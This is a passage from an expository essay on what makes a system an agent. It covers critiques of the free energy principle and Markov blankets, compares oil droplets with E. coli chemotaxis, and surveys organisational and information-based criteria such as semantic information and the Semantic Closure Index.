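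For example, suppose a bacterium is near the cell 20% of the time. A receptor responds 80% of the time when one is near and 5% of the time when none is. Its overall probability of responding is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, so a response has a surprise of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bacterium is near when the receptor responds is 0.16/0.2, or 80%.

| Belief that a bacterium is near | Error | Free energy |
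|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 1.83 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 0.09 | 1.70 |

Revising the belief can lower the free energy only to 1.61. To lower it further, the cell has to change what it senses. A silent receptor has a probability of 0.8 and a surprise of only 0.22, so a cell that minimised free energy under this model would move away from bacteria. To describe a cell that hunts them, we need a model in which such a cell's receptor normally responds.

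This theory treats what is typical of a system as what it prefers. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) makes this explicit by rating what a system senses as worse the more surprising it is. Like the view that goals are attractors, the theory has trouble with lions. Their hunts usually fail, so it implies that they prefer to fail. A defender could say that the model should cover only the states in which a lion remains a lion, but those include having just missed a gazelle.

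### Pendulums that infer each other

Kirchhoff and colleagues apply the theory to two pendulum clocks that hang from the same movable beam. Each pendulum moves the other by rocking the beam, and in time their swings synchronise, as Christiaan Huygens discovered in the seventeenth century. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat one pendulum as the inside, the other as the outside and the beam as the Markov blanket between them. Because the pendulums are synchronised, we can work out the state of one from the state of the other, so we can describe each as inferring the other. In the theory, lowering free energy by both inferring and acting is called active inference, and Kirchhoff and colleagues call the pendulums' version "mere active inference".

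An observer can infer the motion of one synchronised pendulum from the motion of the other, but it doesn't follow that either pendulum makes such inferences. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* makes the same distinction in its table of examples, which lists synchronised pendulums among natural phenomena and the free energy principle among the tools that scientists construct.

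The beam is also unlikely to be a Markov blanket. Both pendulums push on it, so its movement depends on their combined push. If the beam is still while one pendulum pulls it to the left, the other must be pulling it to the right. Someone who knows what the beam is doing can therefore learn more about one pendulum by looking at the other, which a Markov blanket would rule out. This case is not unusual, since Huygens's own clocks settled into swinging in opposite directions.

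### Accepting that agents are everywhere

Some supporters of the principle accept that pendulums have agency and extend the result, though most people would take it as a sign that the definition is flawed. *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, 2022) defines agency for any two quantum systems that remain distinct from each other. It describes the boundary between them as a set of bits that each system alternately writes and reads. A system is only a "trivial" agent if its internal workings treat all the bits alike, so that swapping any two would make no difference. A nontrivial agent treats some bits differently from others. For example, it might use some to observe its environment, some as a memory, and the rest as a source of energy and an outlet for waste heat.

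This definition mentions neither brains nor life, and Fields and colleagues say that even quantum fields and black holes can count as agents. They assume that systems choose freely how to read and write their bits, and they justify applying this assumption so widely with a theorem by the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen. According to the theorem, if an experimenter's choices are not fully determined by past events that could have influenced them, then neither are the responses of the particles in the experiment.

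But a system can be undetermined without having a goal. The moment when a radioactive atom decays may have no prior cause, yet nobody thinks the atom is trying to decay then. In *Life, its origin, and its distribution*, Fields and Levin (2025) anticipate the objection that this is mere randomness, and answer that even randomness gives a system some autonomy, enough to place it at the bottom of the scale. That may be a reasonable use of "autonomy", but it leaves out having a goal, which was the part of agency that was hard to define.

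Fields and colleagues ask how much agency a system has instead of whether it is an agent. An electron has internal states, such as its charge, but they never change, so they can't implement choices. A rock's internal states do change, as when it absorbs water, but they do not usually implement "interesting choices from our human perspective". With that phrase, Fields and colleagues concede the deflationist's point that the scale depends on the observer. They also mention the energy that flows inside a system. An instrument could measure this energy, but a hurricane has far more of it than a cell. The cell might still rank higher because it uses energy for sensing and memory, but then the ranking depends on sensing and memory rather than persistence.

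They say their framework supports a panpsychist perspective on agency, sentience and cognition, in which mind is present throughout nature. They also reverse the usual burden of explanation by treating "merely physical" systems as the special case that needs explaining. Fields and Levin say more cautiously that the principle and the theorem are consistent with panpsychism but do not require it, because neither is a theory of consciousness.

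Fields and Levin concede that one can state the free energy principle as the tautology that any system remaining distinguishable from its environment must behave in a way that keeps it distinguishable. They defend describing such systems as agents by what researchers gain from applying the tools of behavioural science to them, and they cite results in biomedicine, mainly Levin's work on cells and tissues. This defence would exclude rocks only because treating them as agents is no use to us, which is also Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern.

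### Are the blankets real, and how common are they?

Critics have focused on the Markov blanket because the rest of the theory depends on it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A "Pearl blanket" is a set of variables in a scientist's model that helps to simplify the analysis. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues object to finding the first kind and then drawing conclusions about the second. The colleague's weather report is a Pearl blanket, but it isn't a physical boundary around the woman in the office and doesn't make her a separate being.

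Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but deny that the division is sharp. A scientist can start with a blanket as a mere tool and then add to the model the processes that produce a real boundary, such as those that build a cell's membrane. Each addition makes the model a more specific claim about the world. This is a fair account of how models improve, and it means that the added processes, not the blanket alone, have to justify any claim that the boundary is real.

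Seth and colleagues make a similar distinction between being a model and having one. An outside observer can describe Watt's governor as a model of its surroundings, because the angle of its arms varies with the speed of the engine. They think brains are more likely to *have* models, which they use to make predictions. To support the claim that a system has a model, a scientist should be able to derive new, testable predictions from that claim. Ramstead and colleagues say that the free energy principle concerns systems that look as if they have beliefs, and is not a statement about what things "really are". That answers Bruineberg and colleagues' objection, but a deflationist would say the same about agency.

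Vicente Raja and colleagues (2021) call the central move "the Markov blanket trick". If a scientist can draw the blanket after seeing how a system behaves, then almost any behaviour can be redescribed as inference, and no observation could refute the description. They also argue that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, grants that the second argument is valid but rejects its premise. He cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a "weak" blanket in a system approaches 1 as the system grows. Weak blankets let some influence leak through, but the leak shrinks toward zero in larger systems. Ramstead suggests that even candle flames may have such blankets. His reply answers the charge that the principle applies to too little by making it apply to nearly everything,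 as we would expect if the inflationary objection is right. It does not answer the charge of trickery, since a description that fits almost every large system is hard to test on any of them.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) then showed how a flame could have a blanket. Earlier methods tied a blanket to fixed components, which cannot work for a flame because its components keep changing. The paper's algorithm labels each small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it, and can change the labels from moment to moment. In simple numerical experiments, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of swinging steel balls.

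The 2013 exclusion was gone, but Beck and Ramstead did not conclude that fuses are agents. They reasonably held that a Markov blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". In the same year, Fields and Levin used "agent" for every system that stays distinct from its surroundings over time, so supporters of the free energy principle disagree about whether the flame on a fuse is an agent.

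### How few small systems qualify

The proof about large systems contrasts with what happens in small ones. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied some of the simplest random systems, in which the parts influence one another weakly and in proportion to their states. They found that most of these systems don't meet the principle's requirements, which include a Markov blanket and strict limits on the solenoidal flow. The systems that qualify have no asymmetry between perception and action, which is very unusual for a living thing interacting with its environment. The researchers concluded that the principle needed more development before anyone could apply it to life or cognition.

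According to *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), the result about solenoidal flow conflicts with only one reading of the principle, which is not completely faithful to it. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) argue that the critics misinterpreted the relation between surprise and free energy, but credit the critique with improving their field's understanding of what the principle covers. Neither reply shows that the small systems Aguilera and colleagues examined are examples of inference.

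In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found a gap in Friston's original 2013 argument. Friston had assumed that the inside and the outside do not influence each other directly, but he also needed them to be statistically independent once we know the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither condition implies the other.

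Two things can be connected only through a third and still be correlated given the third's present state. Suppose a bell either rings or stays silent at random each minute, and two people in separate rooms write down whether it rang a minute ago. They never influence each other, and only the bell connects them. Their notes match, but the bell's present state can't explain why, because whether it is ringing now doesn't depend on whether it rang a minute ago. In the same way, a blanket's present state may not record the past events that affected both sides.

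Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepted some of the criticisms but replied that none undermined the principle, which applies only when both conditions hold. They acknowledged that early versions had not made this explicit. Later versions condition on the blanket's whole history instead of its present state. This resolves the bell example, because a full record of the bell's rings accounts for both sets of notes. Beck and Ramstead prefer this approach and say that blankets in the older sense are rare, even in systems whose parts influence one another in the right pattern.

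Biehl and colleagues also noted that the error term in the free energy can be arbitrarily large. Friston, Da Costa and Parr found this unremarkable, since the error term is what separates approximate from exact inference. But if the example cell's internal state could stand for almost any probability when the right answer is 80%, it would be a poor candidate for a belief about bacteria.

### Agents as a special kind of thing

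Many who work with the principle do not want pendulums to count as agents, so they have looked for a further condition within the theory. Kirchhoff and colleagues reserve the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "adaptive active inference". Such a system models the future, including the results of its possible actions, and selects the action with the lowest expected free energy. They imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam, searching for one whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum. A more familiar case is an animal that can't swim and avoids a riverbank because of what would happen if it fell in.

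This condition plausibly excludes flames, hurricanes and thermostats, none of which compares possible futures. Whether it includes the white blood cell is less clear. Even the animal on the riverbank might keep its distance by reflex, if natural selection had eliminated animals that went too close. Kirchhoff and colleagues allow that an organism can *be* a model of its surroundings without containing one, as the body of a fish reflects the properties of water. By that standard, the shape of a flame could also be a model, because it reflects the air currents around it. If an agent has to contain a model and use it to compare outcomes, we need evidence of this from inside the system, and many simple organisms may not qualify.

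Friston and colleagues (2022) propose a condition that depends only on which states influence which. They distinguish inert systems, which have no active states, from active ones. Some active systems are "strange", meaning that their active states do not directly influence their internal states. A strange system's internal states can register its actions only through the effects of those actions on what it senses. We can therefore describe the system as inferring its own actions as well as the state of the world, and Friston and colleagues say that this gives it "apparent autonomy or agency".

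Something like this happens in humans when we see and feel where our hand has ended up. But a simple thermostat seems to have the same pattern of influences, because its heater affects the switch only by changing the temperature that the thermostat senses. Friston and colleagues also require that random disturbances to the system's own states average out, but this would not obviously exclude a thermostat either. An engineer could check for a pattern of influences, unlike a model of the future, but this criterion seems to include very simple systems, as neutral criteria usually do.

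### A test on chemical spots

By 2026, both the wide and the narrow use of the principle had supporters. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses nested blankets to illustrate how agency might scale up, and suggests that colonies and social groups could have their own blankets. By contrast, *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) warns that active inference can project human-like cognition onto other systems. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) identifies the principle's generality as the main complaint against it.

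Most of this debate has been about definitions and proofs. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) instead measured whether a lifelike structure has the blanket that the theory leads us to expect. He simulated two chemicals spreading across a surface, one of which consumes the other to make more of itself. Under the right conditions, the consuming chemical forms spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die. The spots look like good candidates for having a Markov blanket, since each has a clear edge and exchanges material with its surroundings.

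Pearson compared the average concentration of the second chemical inside each spot with the average in a ring just outside, using about 96,000 observations from one long simulation. He measured how much knowing one average helps predict the other, in units of information called nats, where zero means the two are independent. If the edge of a spot were a Markov blanket, this measure should fall close to zero once the state of the edge is known.

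| What we know about the edge | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| The flow of both chemicals across it | 0.130 |
| The concentration of both chemicals at it | 0.061 |

Knowing the concentrations at the edge removed only about a fifth of the dependence, and knowing the flow across the edge increased it. The reason is the same as for the beam. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so once we know the flow, we can infer more about the concentration on one side from the concentration on the other.

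When Pearson took into account a thicker boundary, a band of the surroundings about as wide as a spot's radius, the inside of the spot became almost independent of whatever lay beyond the band. The same was true of discs of the same size that he placed in the gaps between spots, and these needed only a thinner band. So a thick enough boundary does act as a blanket, but this is a result of how chemicals diffuse and doesn't distinguish spots from empty patches.

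Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards. He points out that this pattern, though it looks like a sign of life, is not evidence that a spot is inferring anything, because one can calculate the same number either way. His test covers only one chemical model in one regime, uses averages, and looks at single moments, though a blanket might need to be defined over a history. Even so, it is a rare test in which a particular kind of object could have failed the theory's central condition, and the spots did fail it for the natural choice of boundary.

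*A Matter of Time* (2026), a general theory of agency, keeps Markov blankets and active inference as ways to redescribe a system but denies that having a blanket makes a system alive or an agent. It instead bases agency on organisational closure, in which the processes that make up a system depend on one another for their continued existence.

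## Oil droplets and bacteria: self-maintenance as the dividing line

A drop of oil in alkaline water and a bacterium in a pond can both move up a chemical gradient. The bacterium, unlike the droplet, uses energy from its food to make and repair nearly every part of itself, including the parts it steers with. According to *A Matter of Time*, biological agency depends on self-maintenance but also requires more. Comparing the two should show how far self-maintenance alone can separate agents from other systems.

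### How a droplet climbs a gradient

To make the droplet, chemists dissolve oleic anhydride in an oil called nitrobenzene and put a drop of the mixture in strongly alkaline water. Where the oil meets the water, the oleic anhydride turns into oleic acid, which behaves like soap. *Evolution of Proliferative Model Protocells Highly Responsive to the Environment* explains that the oleic acid lowers the droplet's surface tension, the force that pulls a liquid's surface together. When the tension is uneven, liquid flows along the surface from low tension to high, which is called Marangoni flow.

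Suppose the reaction happens to run slightly faster on the droplet's left side. The surface tension falls there, so liquid flows along the surface from left to right. This flow drags the nearby water with it, which pushes the droplet to the left. Inside the droplet, oil circulates back to the left side and brings fresh fuel, so the reaction there stays faster. According to *Droplets* (Hanczyc, 2014), such a droplet can keep moving for minutes to hours, until its fuel runs out or its waste slows the reaction too much.

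The droplet steers in the same way. If the water is more alkaline on one side, the reaction runs faster there and the droplet moves in that direction, although no part of it measures alkalinity and signals another part to move.

Some droplets move without a reaction, but only while a gradient in the surrounding water makes their surface tension uneven. Hanczyc compares them to a ball rolling down a hill. Such droplets have moved through a maze to the exit by following the steepest gradient, which an onlooker could easily take for problem-solving.

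### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, about two thousandths of a millimetre long, compares the food around it now with the food around it a few seconds ago, rather than comparing the food at its two ends. It swims using several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a straight run for about a second. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles randomly.

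Receptors on the cell's surface control how often it tumbles. *Minimal model explanations of cognition* (Brancazio and Meyer, 2023) gives an estimate of 8,000 receptors of five types. Active receptors set off a chemical signal that makes the flagella turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. When food molecules such as the amino acid aspartate bind to the receptors, the receptors become less active. The cell then tumbles less, so a run toward more food lasts longer.

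This would not be enough by itself. In water with plenty of food everywhere, the receptors would stay quiet and the cell would hardly ever tumble, whichever way it was going. *E. coli* avoids this by adapting. One enzyme attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors and so makes them more active. Another enzyme removes the tags, and works faster when the receptors are active. In a simplified model, with m for the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and a for the receptors' activity,

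dm/dt = r − ba,

where r and b are positive constants. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when a = r/b. The amount of food doesn't appear in this condition, so the cell returns to the same rate of tumbling in any steady concentration.

A rise in food reduces the receptors' activity within a fraction of a second, but the number of methyl groups on them takes seconds or longer to adjust, and in the meantime the cell tumbles less. The methyl groups therefore work as a short memory of how much food there was a little while ago, and the receptors' activity depends on the difference between that level and the current one.

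An experimenter can disable this steering system without stopping the cell's metabolism, and the cell will keep growing if it has enough food. The droplet's steering can't be disabled on its own, because the same reaction steers and moves it.

### Movement that meets a need

Brancazio and Meyer argue that droplets lack the essential features of cognition. They were responding to the philosopher Patrick McGivern, who argued that if droplets are valuable as minimal models of cognition, they must themselves be cognitive. Brancazio and Meyer understand cognition as sensing and moving in a coordinated way that serves what the system needs to keep existing. As they note, this is very close to what others mean by autonomous agency, so their argument also bears on whether droplets are agents.

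On this view, the droplet gains nothing by climbing the gradient toward alkaline water, and the reaction that moves it does not help keep it in existence. A bacterium that reaches more aspartate can use it as food.

The same difference appears in how organisms and droplets respond to their own trails. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell that crawls in search of food, leaves slime behind it and avoids places where it finds slime, which saves it from searching them twice. When it has no fresh territory left, it stops avoiding the slime. An oil droplet also leaves a trail of waste that repels it, but it cannot ignore the trail when circumstances change, and it gains nothing by avoiding it.

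Brancazio and Meyer also endorse an argument by Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno that outside conditions alone determine the droplet's direction. This is less convincing than the argument about needs, because the circulation inside a droplet also affects its path, and a bacterium's overall direction depends on where the food is.

Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, agrees that the oil droplet has no needs of the relevant kind. Like a rock, it lasts until something destroys it. But he argues that the reaction on its surface, the flow this causes and the resulting movement together form another system. This system lasts only while energy passes through it, and it moves toward places where the reaction runs faster. In another of his examples, metal beads half-submerged in oil form branching chains under a high voltage, and the chains shift to span higher voltages,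 which they need to persist. In a third, the chemical spots that Pearson simulated drift toward the chemical they consume.

Brancazio and Meyer reply that the droplet's movement helps only by accident, if at all. Droplets that carry their own fuel give a further reason for doubt, because a faster reaction uses the fuel up sooner. Climbing the gradient could therefore shorten the process it is supposed to preserve.

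It is harder to say what makes the bacterium's movement more than an accident. One suggestion is that a bacterium responds to how well its metabolism is working, and some bacteria do, including *E. coli* in some circumstances. Egbert describes how researchers test for this with mutants that can't digest a particular attractant. If the mutants still swim toward it, they must be responding to the chemical itself and not to any benefit from it. The receptors described above respond to the chemical itself. They even lead *E. coli* toward methyl-aspartate, a relative of aspartate that it can't use as food.

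By this measure, the reaction on the droplet's surface responds more directly to its own condition than the best-understood steering system in bacteria does. The bacterial system differs in that the rest of the cell builds and repairs it, and it usually helps keep the cell alive. A definition that uses this difference has to cover how the whole system is organised as well as what triggers its movements.

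### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) give the best-known definition of this kind in *Defining Agency*. They start from an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in an environment, and derive three conditions from it.

*Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A gas has no boundary except its container, but a cell makes its own membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if agents needed an observer to pick them out, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

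*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of its activity and doesn't just undergo what happens to it. It is hard to say exactly what this involves. It can't mean that the system supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind carries it. Nor can statistics on what influences what easily capture it, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off one move almost identically after the first moment. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent at least sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. If S is the state of the system and E is the state of the environment, then

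dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E),

where F and G depend on conditions p. The two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The asymmetry comes from a further rule, Δp = H(S), by which the system's state sometimes changes p. The diver's leg muscles do this when they replace standing on rock with falling through air, and *E. coli* does it when it switches from running to tumbling.

A deflationist can object that the modeller decides what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the state. If we include the direction of the flagella in S, the switch becomes an ordinary change of state and the extra rule disappears. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their account is incomplete.

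*Normativity* requires the system to regulate its activity by its own standard of success. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from within the person, but they are not actions because the person doesn't regulate them by any such standard. We also need asymmetry. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's own standard, since the kitten has to keep its temperature within certain limits to live, but the mother is the one acting.

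### Closure and precariousness

Unless we can say what kind of system meets these conditions, they only restate what people mean by "agent". Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if separated from the network. Processes outside the network can affect it, and it can depend on them, but they don't depend on it. Sunlight is therefore not part of a plant. The network is an agent if it also changes its interaction with its environment in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes.

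Read literally, the first half of this definition seems to fit the droplet's reaction, flow and movement, since the reaction drives the flow and the flow brings fuel to the reaction. It may also fit a candle flame. *A Matter of Time* takes a stricter requirement, closure of constraints, from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction in a fraction of a second and comes out unchanged, but over hours or days it breaks down and the cell has to replace it. We therefore have to consider each constraint on two timescales, a short one on which it channels a process and a longer one on which something else produces or repairs it.

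A system has closure if its constraints produce and repair one another. In *E. coli*, the membrane keeps the enzymes together so that they can work, and some of these enzymes make the molecules for new membrane. Other molecular machines make the enzymes, and they too depend on the membrane to hold in what they need. The cell still needs food from outside, so closure doesn't mean isolation. The moving droplet and the candle flame lack closure, because the droplet's reaction doesn't produce the oil or the boundary between oil and water, and the flame doesn't make its wick.

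Closure matters for agency because it might explain how a system can have its own standard of success. The parts of a cell are always decaying, and the cell survives only if its activity replaces them. Barandiaran and colleagues call this precariousness. They argue that because some of the things a cell might do keep it going and others don't, there is something it ought to do for its own sake, not an observer's. A planet can't fail in this way because it follows its orbit whatever happens. A bacterium fails when it climbs a gradient of methyl-aspartate, which attracts it but which it can't use as food, just as a fish fails when it bites a lure.

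This argument moves from what a cell needs in order to continue to what it ought to do. A deflationist can accept the need and reject the "ought", since a hurricane also needs warm water to continue and nobody thinks it ought to stay over the sea. A defender can reply that the hurricane doesn't regulate anything to stay there. But even for a cell that regulates itself to continue, the word "ought" adds something to the description. As a standard, the cell's needs still have an advantage over the thermostat's dial, because we can find out what a cell needs by studying it, without asking what anyone wants from it.

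Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a bacterium swimming up a gradient meets all three conditions. The case for the droplet is weaker by the same reasoning.

| Condition | Drop of oil | Surface reaction, flow and movement together | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No: it holds together because oil and water don't mix | Partly: the processes support each other, but don't make the drop they need | Yes: it makes its own membrane and most of its other parts |
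| Interactional asymmetry | Doubtful: its movement starts inside it, but nothing regulates it | Doubtful: the reaction causes the movement, but nothing adjusts how it does so | Yes: it switches between running and tumbling |
| Normativity | No: it doesn't have to do anything to persist | Doubtful: it can die out, but moving may not prolong it | Yes: its steering can succeed or fail at keeping it alive |

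### Scrambling the link to the surroundings

The table relies on judgement. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a quantitative test, which measures how much a system's survival depends on the information it has about its surroundings. "Information" here just means a statistical correlation between the system and its surroundings, so even a rock has some if its temperature varies with the weather.

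The test is to scramble the correlation between a system and its environment and measure how the system's survival changes. One of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples is a bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers where. If we move many such birds to random places, they won't find their food and more of them will die within a year. Rocks swapped between fields will crumble no faster than before. The *viability value* of the information is how well the system survives with its correlations intact minus how well it survives with them scrambled. This value can be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it, so the definition allows for error, as an account of normativity should.

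They also measure how much of the information matters. In their simplest model, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle one. It has exact information about where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. It can eat from the place it is in or from either neighbouring place. It therefore needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or within reach, with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That takes

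2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits.

We can scramble the other 0.95 bits without affecting the system's survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the information that does affect survival *semantic information*, and suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of this information.

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a simulated forager that moves at a constant speed, uses fuel all the time and turns toward any fuel its sensor detects. The researchers made the sensor less accurate in steps, running the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. A sensor that gives the fuel's direction to within 22.5° either way supplies 3 bits, and one accurate to within 45° supplies 2. At low noise levels, the forager lived about as long as it did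 with a perfect sensor, because it collects any fuel within a certain distance of its path and so doesn't have to aim perfectly. Past a certain noise threshold, its expected lifetime fell sharply.

A drop of oil would score close to zero on this test, since it remains a drop wherever it goes. A bacterium that needs to find food would score higher. The test separates the two without reference to beliefs, desires or how either system came to exist. It also appears to exclude hurricanes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that if we swap hurricanes between different patches of warm sea, they will be in much the same condition an hour later.

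That last result depends on how we do the swapping. Hurricanes form over warm sea, so their location is correlated with its temperature. If we moved them to random places on Earth and waited a week, most would dissipate much sooner than if left alone. The hurricane scores lower than the bird because the experimenter moves it only to places that suit it, whereas a random place in the forest is bad for the bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on the starting conditions, the timescale, the boundary of the system and the measure of viability. They suggest choosing the first three to maximize the amount of semantic information or a similar quantity. This would remove some of the arbitrariness, but it might also increase the hurricane's score.

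### From self-maintenance to anticipation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a single scale, whereas *A Matter of Time*, by Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson, separates four conditions that other accounts often conflate.

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | Order that lasts without maintaining its own constraints |
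| Goal-directedness | Responds to disturbances in ways that favour its own survival | Pursuing a goal set from outside, or just settling into equilibrium |
| Agency | Adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in advance, using an internal organisation that it maintains itself | Fixed feedback that controls variables chosen by someone else |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as success | Adjusting settings within a fixed range of options |

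López-Díaz and Gershenson don't think every system must pass through these stages in order. Some synthetic vesicles, tiny compartments made of polymer, can grow and multiply without being agents. Viruses evolve, but they rely on a host to produce most of what they need.

On this theory, a simple thermostat lacks autonomy and agency, and the droplet lacks autonomy. *E. coli* has autonomy and goal-directedness, but whether it has agency depends on what counts as anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe anticipation partly in terms of traces of the past that affect what a system does next, and *E. coli*'s methyl groups are such a trace because they affect where it goes. But they also require the system to be able to revise the connection between sensing and acting. *E. coli* does this modestly by changing its mix of receptors as it grows in denser cultures.

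They propose several measures to make such judgements less dependent on wording. The main one, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns "interpreters", the parts of a system that turn a signal into a response. The genome of a cell contains instructions for building the machinery that reads the genome, and that machinery maintains the genome in turn. López-Díaz and Gershenson call this semantic closure. The index measures how far a system produces its own interpreters:

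SCI = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i).

Here W(i) is the importance of interpreter i to the system's survival. The factor internal(i) is 1 if processes inside the system maintain the interpreter, and functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the connection between sensing and acting. Each factor is 0 if its condition fails.

Suppose the steering system of *E. coli* has three interpreters, with invented weights in parentheses: the receptors (5), the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups (3) and the switch that reverses the flagella (2). A normal cell makes all three, so its index is 10/10 = 1. If a mutant can't make the enzymes and an experimenter supplies them, its index is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

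No single number can establish closure, so López-Díaz and Gershenson also set out a six-step procedure. It might go as follows for the steering of *E. coli*.

1. **Specify the target.** We decide to explain how the cell climbs a gradient of aspartate over ten minutes, and provisionally draw the system's boundary at its outer membrane.
2. **Separate the constraints from faster processes.** The receptors last much longer than the signals that pass through them, so we treat the receptors as constraints.
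3. **Draw a graph of what enables what.** Arrows show which parts produce, repair or regulate which others. We also record anything that comes from outside, such as food.
4. **Disturb each constraint.** We remove the enzymes and check that the cell loses its ability to climb the gradient in the way the graph predicts, and not because the treatment has made it ill.
5. **Test whether it regenerates.** We destroy some of the receptors and see whether the cell replaces them. We may need longer than ten minutes for this.
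6. **Repeat with other choices.** We try different boundaries, timescales and disturbances, and report how far the result depends on them.

These are proposals, and López-Díaz and Gershenson call their programme preliminary. For the vesicles, for example, they say the index should be low but don't calculate it from measurements.

Their measure of anticipation is still unsettled, and *E. coli* might anticipate by one version of it but not by another. One version measures how much a system's internal state improves predictions of its actions when its present circumstances and history are already known. In *E. coli*, the methyl groups depend almost entirely on the concentrations that the cell has recently met, so anyone who knew that history could work them out. They would add almost nothing to the predictions, and the cell would score close to zero. Another version leaves out the history and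 is about predicting future survival, and the methyl groups could improve those predictions considerably.

### Where the boundary goes

The mutant's index was 0.7 because we treated the experimenter as outside the system. If we count the experimenter and the mutant as one system, every interpreter has an internal source and the index returns to 1. The thermostat had the same problem, since it passed Kenton and colleagues' test only when its designers counted as part of the system. The dispute about the droplet also depends on where we draw the system's boundary, because Egbert and his critics agree that the oil doesn't maintain itself.

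Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that, on their definition, the boundary follows from which processes depend on which. The experimenter doesn't depend on the mutant, so the two don't form a network. But the boundary is sometimes wider than we might expect. Many termites can't digest wood without the microbes in their gut, and many of those microbes can't live anywhere else. By this definition, a termite and its microbes form one individual. That is reasonable, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow autonomous systems to overlap, so the termite and each microbe may be individuals as well. When the termite walks toward a log, we then have to ask which of these systems is acting.

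This dependence on a boundary is less of a problem than it seems, because once we have chosen a boundary, we can't choose whether the system inside it replaces a damaged receptor. Checking several boundaries, as *A Matter of Time* recommends, can also show that a result is an artefact of one odd choice. Deflationists can still object that we have no rule yet for choosing among reasonable boundaries that give different results.

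### Goals that survival does not explain

Organisms do many things that are bad for their survival. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. If a system's goals come only from what it needs to keep going, it is hard to see how migrating to spawn could be one of the salmon's goals.

White blood cells are an even more awkward case, since they are the standard example of a cell that seems to be trying to do something. A white blood cell that catches a bacterium protects the body, but often dies soon afterwards. If we scrambled the correlation between the cell's movements and the bacterium's position, the cell might live longer. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, the information that guides the chase would then have negative value for the cell, as it does for a bacterium that swims away from food. The measure gives a more sensible result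 if we take the whole body as the system, but then the goal belongs to the body, not the cell.

One response is to add reproduction to survival, as Bourrat and Barron do. This covers the salmon, and it covers the bee if we include the relatives whose nest it defends. But a salmon's own parts don't depend on whether it has offspring, so precariousness no longer explains why reproducing is a standard for the salmon. The explanation has to come from natural selection, and organisational theories were meant to avoid relying on a system's history.

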